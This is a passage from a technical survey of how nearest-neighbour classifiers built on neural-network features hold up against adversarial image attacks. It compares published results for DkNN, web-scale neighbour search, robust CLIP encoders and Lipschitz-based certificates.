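| GTSRB | BIM, ε = 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
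| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

All of these attacks targeted the network without accounting for the neighbour search. The figures for Carlini-Wagner are probably high because, with κ = 0, the attack searches for an image that only just crosses the network's decision boundary, and such an image may still have neighbours mostly from the correct class. BIM keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, and DkNN recovered far fewer of its images.

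Credibility was a better warning sign. On attacked traffic signs it was below 0.5 for most images, while the network's softmax probability for the wrong class was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. Credibility was also low on images outside the classes the network was trained on. When the MNIST model received pictures of letters, mean credibility was 6%, compared with a mean softmax probability of 33%. For the SVHN model on CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 15% and 52%. High credibility for a label other than the official one also led Papernot and McDaniel to mislabelled images in the MNIST and SVHN test sets.

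The neighbours can also help explain a mistake. An ImageNet network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and the photograph's ten nearest training images in that class all showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were now images of tennis players dressed in white on green backgrounds.

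Papernot and McDaniel also tried one adaptive attack. For each target image, it picks as a guide the training example of another class with the closest first-layer output. It then alters the target to match the guide's first-layer output as closely as the budget allows. This succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1. They argued that the successful images were ambiguous to people too, or really showed the wrong digit. But an attacker only needs to gather enough wrong-class neighbours, not copy one image. Sitawarin and Wagner used this to build a gradient attack that reduced DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 17.4% at the smaller budget of ε = 0.2.

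### A search of billions of web images

In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Like Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, they assume that an attack pushes an image off the surface on which natural images lie. They try to bring it back by replacing it with its nearest neighbours in a huge collection of real photographs, which they then classify.

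Their classifier is ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The layer they mainly use outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 100,352 numbers per image. They average each channel over the grid, then reduce the resulting 2,048 numbers to 256 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The search returns the 50 nearest images by Euclidean distance.

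These neighbours do not need human labels. The network has classified every stored image in advance, and the system averages the softmax probabilities of the 50 neighbours. Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any ImageNet class, and their probabilities are spread thinly over many classes. To reduce their influence, Dubey and colleagues sort each neighbour's probabilities from largest (s₁) to smallest and give the neighbour the weight

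w = (s₁ − s₂)³ + (s₁ − s₃)³ + … + (s₁ − s₂₁)³

A neighbour with a probability of 0.9 for one class and 0.005 for each of the next twenty gets a weight of about 14.3. A neighbour with 0.2 for its top class and 0.04 for each of the next twenty gets about 0.08, so it counts about 1/175 as much. With a billion stored images, this weighting raised accuracy under attack from 41.5% to 46.2% in one of the settings below.

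The attacker used ten steps of PGD and could change an image by up to 6% of its l2 norm. For an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, spreading that change evenly moves each value by 0.03, close to the 8/255 limit often used on CIFAR-10. In Dubey and colleagues' grey-box setting, the attacker has the same ResNet-50 but does not know about the neighbour search. In their black-box setting, the attacker computes the changes on a smaller network, ResNet-18, and hopes they transfer to the ResNet-50.

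| Reference images | Clean accuracy | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50 alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Flickr photographs, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Social-media images chosen by hashtag, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Social-media images chosen at random, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

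The defence lost 29 points of clean accuracy when it searched only the ImageNet training set. Each doubling of the collection added roughly the same number of points, and choosing images whose hashtags matched ImageNet classes added one to four more at the same size. A billion images chosen this way gave higher accuracy than 50 billion random ones, although the larger collection also used more heavily compressed features. Many of the remaining errors were between similar classes, such as a golden retriever labelled as a labrador.

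The defence did much worse once the attacker knew about the search. Dubey and colleagues designed one attack that raises the loss on an image and its neighbours together, and another that pushes the image's features away from those of its neighbours. They concede that the defence gave only limited robustness against an attacker who had the network, the feature extractor and the same billion images. They then gave attacker and defender 500 million images each and varied how many they shared. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defence still worked when the overlap was small. They argue that the defence could be used in practice because an attacker would struggle to assemble the same hundreds of millions of images.

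That is a weak basis for a defence. Both attacks ran for only ten steps, and neither steered the features towards those of an image from another class. An attack that does, such as Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack, needs the feature extractor and one suitable guide image. The attacker can supply the guide image without a copy of the database. If the altered image's features land among those of dog images, its neighbours will mostly be dogs in any large collection the defender searches.

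### Choosing the layer, the distance and k

The three hybrids make these choices:

| | Papernot and McDaniel | Sitawarin and Wagner | Dubey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers searched | All | One | One |
| Distance | Cosine | Euclidean | Euclidean |
| Neighbours | 75 per layer | 75 | 50 |
| Search | Approximate | Exact | Approximate |
| Reference set | Training set | Training set | Up to 50 billion web images |
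| How neighbours combine | Label counts, calibrated | Majority vote | Weighted average of softmax outputs |

Dubey and colleagues compared four depths of ResNet-50 and found that later layers generally gave higher accuracy, but earlier layers lost less accuracy as the attack grew. Small pixel changes alter early features only slightly, but these features also respond to shifts, lighting and other differences unrelated to the class. DkNN searches every layer but doesn't avoid this trade-off, because it adds up the votes from all of them. In the example of the altered 4, the last two layers contributed 143 votes for the wrong label, which outweighed the two early layers' preference for the right one.

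Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If the query is (1, 0), Euclidean distance puts (1, 1) closer than (3, 0), while cosine distance puts (3, 0) closer because it points the same way. For vectors of length 1, the two measures rank neighbours identically, since

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and v. A system that uses cosine distance is therefore the same as one that scales every vector to length 1 and uses Euclidean distance. The scaling affects robustness, because short vectors turn more easily than long ones. A change of length 0.1 can turn a feature vector of length 10 by about 0.01 radians, but one of length 0.5 by about 0.2. The half-margin bound still holds in the scaled space, but any limit on how far an attacker can move the features has to take the scaling into account.

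With a larger k, one stray example cannot decide the vote. If the vote is between two classes and k = 75, an attacker needs at least 38 neighbours from the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel chose k = 75 by grid search. In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose with k and levelled off at about 50. Class size limits k, but 75 is far below that limit even on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class.

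A large k also makes robustness harder to measure. Sitawarin and Wagner note that finding the smallest change that fools the classifier is intractable when k is large, so they had to use a heuristic attack, and their certificates cover only k = 1. A hybrid with k = 75 may be more robust than one with k = 1, but its robustness is also easier to overestimate.

### Storage and lookup

The choice of layer largely determines how much storage is needed. In the MNIST network, the four layers output 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10 numbers. At four bytes per number, storing all of them for 60,000 training images takes about 3.8 gigabytes, while storing only the third layer takes about 31 megabytes. The first layer takes up nearly four-fifths of DkNN's storage.

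An exact search of the third layer takes about 7.7 million multiplications per image (60,000 × 128), which is trivial for modern hardware. Searching all four layers takes about 950 million. Sitawarin and Wagner use an exact search from Faiss, a library for similarity search, because they want the correct order and exact distances for all 75 neighbours.

DkNN replaces exact search with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar vectors the same code with high probability. The system then compares the query only with stored vectors that share its code. This is much faster in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it can miss a true neighbour. When it does, the half-margin bound no longer applies, because the bound assumes that the search returns the closest example. A miss could also help an attacker by removing examples of the correct class from the vote.

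At web scale, an exact search is impractical. A billion vectors of 256 numbers fill about a terabyte, and comparing a query with all of them takes 256 billion multiplications. Storing 1,000 softmax probabilities for each image in the same format would add another four terabytes. For the 50-billion collection, the vectors alone would fill about 51 terabytes, so Dubey and colleagues stored each feature in very few bits. They report that approximate search can find neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds. Building and storing the index takes more resources than searching it, and the defender has to recompute the index whenever the network changes.

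### Replacing the distance with a trained response

*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) removes the need to choose a layer or a distance. For each query, the method creates a faint pattern that barely changes the network's output when added to the query image. It fine-tunes the network's last layer for one pass over the data, so that the query with the pattern falls into a new dummy class while other images keep their usual labels. It then adds the pattern to every reference image and ranks the images by the probability the network gives to the dummy class, which is highest for images that the network treats much like the query.

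Ghosh and colleagues dimmed images from the reference set or added random noise to them, then tested whether each altered image still retrieved its original. On MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, their method was more stable than Euclidean or cosine distance on the features of the network's second-to-last layer. It also requires far more computation, because each query needs its own fine-tuning and a new pass of the reference images through the network.

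Ghosh and colleagues prove that the retrieved neighbours stay the same under any change to the query smaller than γ/(2L). Here γ is the margin by which the query with its pattern falls into the dummy class, and L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. The proof assumes that the fine-tuned network stays fixed when the query changes, but in use the method would fine-tune on the altered query. The training also does nothing to keep L small, and with a large L the guaranteed distance is close to zero. When they tried adversarial changes instead of random noise, their method failed to retrieve the correct neighbours, as did both standard distances.

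## Which learned features make the neighbour vote robust

A neighbour search protects an image only if a small change to its pixels causes only a small change in its features. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, so the choice of network matters at least as much as the vote. In June 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner compared the features of eleven networks on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. The figures below come from that comparison and predate their stronger 2020 attack, which found smaller changes that fool the classifier.

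### Features learned with and without labels

All the MNIST networks had the same architecture, and four of them learned from digit labels. One of the four was an ordinary network, and another added the soft nearest neighbour loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The other two used mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Input mixup blends the images, while manifold mixup also blends features inside the network.

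Three more networks learned without digit labels. An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer and reconstructs it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does the same but encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a point. A rotation network predicts whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Sitawarin and Wagner reasoned that features with enough information to reconstruct a whole image might be harder to disrupt with a small change to the image.

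| Features searched | Clean accuracy | Mean l2 norm | Accuracy, changes up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 | 89.1% | 76.8% | 55.8% |
| Ordinary network | 98.7% | 2.11 | 91.0% | 50.1% | 11.4% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 99.4% | 1.71 | 85.6% | 26.6% | 5.5% |
| Input mixup | 98.1% | 2.07 | 81.3% | 50.1% | 17.3% |
| Manifold mixup | 98.4% | 2.23 | 90.2% | 52.7% | 17.9% |
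| Autoencoder | 95.1% | 3.07 | 88.6% | 74.5% | 53.4% |
| VAE | 96.8% | 2.09 | 82.0% | 48.8% | 16.7% |
| Rotation | 91.3% | 2.22 | 75.3% | 48.3% | 19.9% |

The autoencoder was the most robust of the seven networks, well ahead of the best earlier mean of 2.3, which came from a defence called ABS with 99.0% clean accuracy. But it gained only half a point of clean accuracy over a search on raw pixels and did slightly worse at all three budgets, so the network contributed almost nothing. A layer that has to keep enough detail to redraw the image probably leaves the distances between images much as they were in the pixels.

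The mean norm also exaggerates the lead of these two. The ordinary network's features gave higher accuracy than raw pixels against changes of length up to 1, and pixels did better only against longer changes. A defender who cares about small changes would therefore choose differently from one who goes by the mean.

Without the neighbour search, the four networks trained on labels had lower means: 1.47 for the ordinary network, 1.25 with the soft nearest neighbour loss, 0.61 with input mixup and 0.97 with manifold mixup. The search seems to have helped every time, but the rise from 1.47 to 2.11 combines a change of classifier with a change of attack. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the networks with the Carlini-Wagner attack and the hybrids with their own gradient attack, which pushes an image's features towards a group of training images from another class. Both figures are upper bounds, and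 if the second attack missed more of the small changes, the hybrid could be no more robust than the network. Comparisons between hybrids are somewhat safer because they all faced the same attack, though it may have worked better on some features than others.

### Features from adversarially trained networks

Sitawarin and Wagner then trained some of the MNIST networks on adversarial examples with a bounded l2 norm. On its own, the network trained this way on digit labels had a clean accuracy of 94.7% and a mean norm of 2.91. Adding the neighbour search raised these to 97.3% and 3.04.

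This fits their argument that a vote makes better use of robust features than a last layer. But most of the gain came from higher clean accuracy. Of the images each classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the classifier without the search still labelled 80.0% correctly under every change the attack tried up to length 2, compared with 82.5% for the classifier with the search.

Adversarial training also improved the features learned without digit labels. The rotation network's hybrid went from 91.3% clean accuracy and a mean of 2.22 to 97.2% and 3.00. The autoencoder's clean accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.4%, while its mean barely changed, from 3.07 to 3.02. The gains in clean accuracy are odd because adversarial training usually lowers it. Sitawarin and Wagner suspect that features which survive an attack are also more likely to be common to all images of a digit, so the digits form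 clearer groups even without labels.

On CIFAR-10, most of the networks trained without labels gave features too poor for the vote to work. The comparison there came down to a 20-layer ResNet and an adversarially trained copy:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean l2 norm | Accuracy, changes up to 0.5 | Up to 1 | Up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 93.0% | 0.21 | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
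| ResNet with kNN | 93.0% | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 80.5% | 1.24 | 68.5% | 49.2% | 27.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet with kNN | 79.5% | 2.30 | 74.5% | 63.7% | 51.5% |

The standard ResNet did worse with the nearest-neighbour search, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that replacing the last layer with a vote consistently makes a network more robust. An attack can shift the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network so easily that a vote among the nearest neighbours gives no protection.

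With adversarially trained features, the mean change needed to fool the hybrid nearly doubled, while clean accuracy fell by one point. This appears to be the strongest result in the paper, but it is also the hardest to believe. Replacing the last layer of the equivalent MNIST network had added only 0.13 to the mean. The training attack took eight steps of length 0.05, so it could move an image by at most 0.4, yet the hybrid appeared to resist changes of 2.30 on average. An evaluation attack that worked poorly on these features would produce the same figures.

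A fairer test keeps the features and the attack fixed and changes only the final classifier. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) does this with a close relative of 1-NN, which compares an input with a few learned reference points, called prototypes, instead of the whole training set. On the same frozen features, the prototype classifiers withstood FGSM and PGD better at moderate and large budgets than a linear layer or a support vector machine (a classifier that seeks the widest gap between classes). So the choice of final classifier can make some difference, but it did not make up for fragile features. On MNIST at an l-infinity budget of 0.2, below the usual 0.3, PGD reduced every classifier's accuracy to zero unless its training had also limited how far the features could move.

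### Two proposed causes

Sitawarin and Wagner tried to explain their MNIST results with two measurements. The first, local intrinsic dimension (LID), describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If the LID is m, the number of stored examples within a small distance r of the point is roughly proportional to rᵐ.

When the LID is high, an input's neighbours lie at similar distances from it. Under this growth law, the hundredth neighbour is about 100^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest, which is about twice as far when m is 6.5 but only 1.37 times as far when m is 14.5. A small change to the input can then reorder its neighbours. Amsaleg and colleagues (2017) proved that as the LID grows without limit, the change needed to turn an input's k-th neighbour into its nearest one shrinks to zero.

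The second measurement is how strongly the features respond to changes in the pixels. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a tiny change in the image. With a norm of 26, a change of length 0.01 can move the features by up to about 0.26. The Jacobian norm cannot provide a certificate because it describes only the immediate surroundings of one image, whereas the Lipschitz constant limits stretching everywhere.

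Sitawarin and Wagner expected low values of both to go with high robustness. They averaged each over a thousand test images. Here are their results beside the mean norm for each hybrid, from most to least robust:

| Features searched | LID | Jacobian norm | Mean l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 12.87 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Autoencoder | 14.48 | 1.47 | 3.07 |
| Adversarially trained network (l2) | 6.47 | 1.76 | 3.04 |
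| Adversarially trained autoencoder (l2) | 9.74 | 0.29 | 3.02 |
| Ordinary network | 8.51 | 26.24 | 2.11 |
| VAE | 9.38 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| Adversarially trained network (l-infinity) | 6.58 | 9.45 | about 2.0 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 7.00 | 37.83 | 1.71 |

The Jacobian norm predicts robustness fairly well. The four most robust hybrids have the four smallest norms, and the least robust has the largest. The rank correlation between norm and robustness is −0.79, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. The norm of 9.45 also fits the finding that gradient masking had made the l-infinity network look more robust than it was.

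The two most robust hybrids have the highest LID, the reverse of the prediction, and the rank correlation between LID and robustness is +0.57. Eight rows are too few to conclude that a high LID helps, but they don't support the idea that a low LID does. One reason may be that the theorem concerns the order of the neighbours, not their labels. If an attack changes the nearest neighbour from one 7 to another, the vote stays the same.

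The VAE fits neither explanation. It is no more robust than the ordinary network, even though its Jacobian norm is a twelfth of that network's and close to the adversarially trained network's, and its LID is well below the autoencoder's.

A likely explanation is that Jacobian norms from different networks are not on the same scale. Multiplying every feature by ten multiplies both the norm and every distance by ten, which leaves the neighbours unchanged. Robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to the norm. If a network has a norm of 2 and a 1-NN margin of 10 in feature space, moving the features by half the margin, or 5, takes a pixel change of about 2.5. With the same norm and a margin of 1, it takes only 0.25. The VAE may place its digits close together, but the comparison cannot confirm this because it leaves out the margins. Sitawarin and Wagner describe the two measurements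 as a sanity check and far from an accurate measure of robustness.

### Why tight clusters did not help

The soft nearest neighbour loss looks made for a neighbour vote, because it rewards a network directly for putting images of the same class near each other. It produced the highest clean accuracy of any hybrid and the lowest robustness. For a batch of b examples with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the loss is

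−(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σ over j ≠ i with yⱼ = yᵢ of e^(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ over k ≠ i of e^(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

The fraction is the probability that another example picked at random from the batch has the same label as example i. Examples closer to i are more likely to be picked, and the temperature T sets how quickly the chance of being picked falls with distance.

Suppose an example has one neighbour of its own class at squared distance 1 and two of other classes at squared distances 2 and 4. With T = 1, the three weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, so the probability is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If the two wrong-class neighbours move to squared distance 9, the probability exceeds 0.999 and the loss is close to zero. At T = 10, the original distances give a probability of only 0.38, because distant points count almost as much as near ones.

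The loss depends only on where the network places the training examples, not on how the features change as an attacker alters an image from one class towards another. For example, two images of different classes might be 1 apart in pixel space. One network places them 10 apart in feature space and changes its features evenly along the line between them, so the features reach the halfway point after a pixel change of 0.5. Another places them 20 apart, but nearly all of the change happens within 0.1 of the first image. The second network has the lower loss, but an attacker starting from the first image needs no more than a fifth of the pixel change to reach the halfway point.

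The measurements on MNIST are consistent with this. Features trained with the loss had a low LID, as one would expect of dense clusters, but also the largest Jacobian norm. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which training examples to label, cites related findings by Su and colleagues on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's final features to shrink towards a single point. In networks without adversarial training, small adversarial changes broke up this arrangement, so compact features on clean images do not imply robustness.

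In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) trained networks to maximise the loss in the hidden layers, which mixes the classes, while the last layer still learned to tell them apart. They argue that forcing each class into its own cluster leaves a network's behaviour undefined for inputs that fall outside every cluster. Mixing raised average accuracy slightly, from 98.8% to 99.2% on MNIST and from 89.7% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10. It also made the credibility scores of DkNN, the hybrid that searches every layer, follow its accuracy under attack more closely. They do not claim that mixing stops adversarial examples. Sitawarin and Wagner tried both maximising and minimising the loss, and reported results only for minimising it, which separates the classes and worked better.

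Frosst and colleagues also found that adversarial training mixed the classes in a network's early layers, although the training objective did not include mixing. On MNIST, the loss rose from 1.39 to 2.21 in the first convolutional layer and from 0.75 to 1.97 in the second. Their use of a fixed temperature of 100 weakens this evidence. If adversarial training only shrinks the features, all the squared distances become small compared with 100, and every other example in the batch becomes about equally likely to be picked as a neighbour. With 128 images of ten digits, the loss would then be close to 2.4 however well separated the classes were.

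### Robust and non-robust features

The experiments so far treat a layer's features as a block. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look at them one by one. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

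- f is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some positive ρ;
- f is γ-robustly useful if the average of the smallest value of y · f(x + δ), over all permitted changes δ, is at least γ, for some positive γ.

Suppose a feature has an average y · f(x) of 0.5. If an attacker can push it the wrong way by 0.3 on every image, the average is still 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can push it by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class on average, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

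To show that non-robust features carry information about the classes, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They then trained a fresh network on it and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. When the new classes were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When they were chosen by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every image of one class as the next, the features a person can see consistently predicted the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

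Their other experiment is more relevant to a neighbour search. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its features in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of the training image. They gave the new image the training image's label. An ordinary network trained on this set, without adversarial training, had good accuracy on clean images and was fairly robust.

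Repeating the procedure with the features of an ordinary network tended to produce images that looked like the unrelated starting image, even though their features matched the intended one. A neighbour search on those features could therefore mistake a picture of a truck for a frog, which is the error an attacker wants. With the adversarially trained network, the attacker has to change what the image shows before the features will match.

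This also explains a suspiciously high accuracy in the 2019 comparison. The rotation network correctly identified the orientation of 99.3% of MNIST digits, although a 1 or an 8 looks much the same upside down. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that it relied on trivial clues, and its features improved sharply once adversarial training made those clues useless.

Later papers dispute parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as the experiments suggest. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. Removing non-robust features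 from a hybrid's search would therefore block the first kind of attack but not the second.

### Large pretrained encoders

People who build an image search today usually use a large pretrained encoder instead of training a small network. Examples are CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, and DINO, which learned from images alone. These encoders work far better for neighbour search than anything available for CIFAR-10 in 2019, but their ordinary versions are no more robust.

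In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested 1-NN classification as a filter for sexually explicit images. The reference set held 500 images each of safe, explicit and borderline material, and a query took the label of the reference image with the highest cosine similarity. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and knew the encoder but not the reference images. To disguise an explicit image, the attacker collected 16 safe images from outside the reference set and altered the query to move its features towards theirs.

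They compared standard encoders with versions fine-tuned by adversarial training. One method, FARE, finds the small change that moves an image's features furthest from where the original encoder put them, then trains the new encoder to keep that distance small:

minimise over the new encoder φ the average of [maximise over δ the squared distance ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²]

This is close to what a neighbour search needs, because it keeps features stable and requires no labels. The other method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match altered ImageNet photographs to their class names.

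| Encoder | Explicit images, clean | Explicit images, attacked | Safe images, clean | Safe images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 4.8% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |

FARE barely reduced CLIP's clean accuracy here, and it was trained with a budget of only 4/255, half that of the test. The robust figures are upper bounds, though, and probably loose ones, because an attacker who could see the stored images would target whichever was easiest to reach instead of an average of 16 others.

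Croce and colleagues also ran a white-box test that amounts to a neighbour search with two stored images. The encoder picks which of two images people judged more similar to a reference image, and the attacker alters the reference. On NIGHTS, a set of synthetic photographs, standard CLIP fell from 87.2% to 0.0% at a budget of 4/255, while the FARE version fell from 90.6% to 74.3%. On BAPPS, which compares distorted copies of the same small patch, the FARE version fell from 74.0% to 19.0%. The two candidates in BAPPS are nearly alike, so the margin between them is probably small, and even a slight shift in a robust encoder's features can reverse the choice.

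These results don't suggest that the vote itself adds protection. Croce and colleagues ran the same kind of attack, which ignores the final classifier, on a detector that puts a small trained classifier on top of a larger CLIP encoder. The detector still caught 28.2% of the attacked explicit images. A neighbour search limited to the same two classes caught 4.2% with standard CLIP features and 82.8% with FARE features. The first two figures come from different encoders, so they can't be used to compare the classifiers, but the gap between the last two comes entirely from the features.

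Other tests of unprotected encoders gave similar results. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) covers systems that detect faulty products by measuring how far an image's features are from those of a few normal examples. The score is the probability that a random faulty item ranks as more abnormal than a random good one, so guessing gives 50%. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the score fell to between 21% and 26% on two standard datasets, so the detector usually ranked the good item as more abnormal. The attack worked through a small stand-in network that predicted the neighbour distances, so a direct attack might lower the score further.

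*Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that an attack on DINOv2, a later version of DINO, can turn an image's features almost at right angles to the originals, and that classification then collapses. The proposed defence feeds the encoder extra learned inputs alongside the image, which keeps the features much closer to the originals. But the tests assume that the attacker does not know these inputs, so they do not measure robustness against a fully informed attacker.

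### Feature geometry as a sign of robustness

If robustness depends on how a network arranges its features, it might be possible to measure the arrangement and skip the attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer the broadest evidence for this. They consider all possible inputs to which a network assigns a class with a probability above 0.9, and estimate how many dimensions that region has. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. They then compute the participation ratio

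(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3.

The ratio is about 10 for photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the region that a standard network assigns to the class. A region that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every image, so an attacker can move almost any image into it with a small change. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust network had a ratio of about 250.

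CLIP shows the same pattern. It can classify an image by finding the text description with the closest features, which is a neighbour search with one stored vector per class. At CIFAR-10's resolution, the region for "a photo of a cat" had a ratio of 2,650. At CLIP's own resolution, the ratios exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, and a string of random letters had about the same ratio as a real description. Training on a very large image collection did not shrink these regions, which is consistent with how easily attackers defeated the standard encoder in the filter test.

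The relationship is a correlation, and the fixed threshold of 0.9 may account for part of it. Robust networks typically give a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image a probability of only 60% to 70%, so the threshold is much stricter for them than for standard networks, which often give more than 95%.

Measurements closer to the neighbour search have been harder to interpret. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images. They trained 45 of the networks adversarially, each with one of three single-step attacks. They compressed the features to three dimensions and measured how far an attack moved each image and how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours still included its own clean version.

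The two kinds of measurement seemed to disagree. Networks trained against an l-infinity attack lost the least accuracy when facing that same attack, but they kept the fewest neighbours. At the largest budget, only 30% of attacked images had their clean version among the nearest ten. The l-infinity attack was simply much weaker than the others, however. At one nominal budget, it cost an undefended network 5.5 points of accuracy, whereas FGSM cost it 23.2. When all the networks faced FGSM at the largest budget, the disagreement disappeared:

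| Training | Accuracy lost | Relative movement of features |
|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Against the l-infinity attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Against FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues see measures of feature geometry as a supplement to accuracy under attack. These measures cannot replace accuracy tests for a hybrid, because measuring how far an attack moves the features still requires an attack, and a weak one will make the features look steadier than they are. Keeping the same neighbours is also a stricter condition than the vote needs, since an image can lose all ten of its original neighbours and keep its label if the new ones belong to the same class.

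## Guarantees from Lipschitz-constrained features

The robustness figures in the comparison of feature extractors came from attacks, so a stronger attack could lower any of them. If the defender knows the network's Lipschitz constant, they can instead prove a lower bound on the robustness of a neighbour search on its features. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) built such a system for MNIST, using a 1-NN search on the features of an autoencoder that could not stretch distances.

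### The certificate

Let f be a feature extractor with Lipschitz constant L under the Euclidean norm. For any two inputs,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Let m be the 1-NN margin of an image x, now measured between feature vectors instead of images. The certificate takes three steps:

1. An attacker adds a change δ to the image. The features move by at most L‖δ‖, while the stored features stay where they are.
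2. By the half-margin bound, which holds in any Euclidean space, the label stays the same if the features move by less than m/2.
3. If ‖δ‖ < m/(2L), the features move by less than m/2, so the label cannot change.

With a margin of 2, the certificate is 1 if L = 1 and 0.5 if L = 2. A larger L does not reduce the certificate if the margin grows in proportion.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* gives a more general guarantee. If a classifier assigns the same label everywhere within r of f(x), and f has Lipschitz constant L around x, the whole system assigns the same label everywhere within r/L of x. A defender can therefore replace half the margin with any better bound for 1-NN, such as the distance to the nearest bisector between stored examples.

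A certificate guarantees that the label is stable but not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a network may have a large certificate for an image it confidently mislabels. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correctly labelled images whose certificate covers the perturbation budget.

### Comparison with the logit margin

A network with an ordinary output layer has a similar certificate. Let m now be the gap between its largest and second-largest logits, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, from image to logits. No change with an l2 norm below

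m / (√2 L)

can alter the label. To see where the √2 comes from, suppose the top logit falls by t and the runner-up rises by t. The vector of logits has then moved by √(t² + t²) = √2 t, which cannot exceed L‖δ‖. The gap has shrunk by 2t, and so by at most √2 L‖δ‖.

In a neighbour search, the two distances can each change by the full L‖δ‖, so their gap can shrink by 2L‖δ‖. With a margin m = 2 and L = 1, the logit bound is 1.41 and the 1-NN bound is 1. The two margins measure different things, so the larger logit bound does not mean that the output layer is more robust. Under the l-infinity norm, each logit can also change by the full L‖δ‖, so the logit bound becomes m/(2L).

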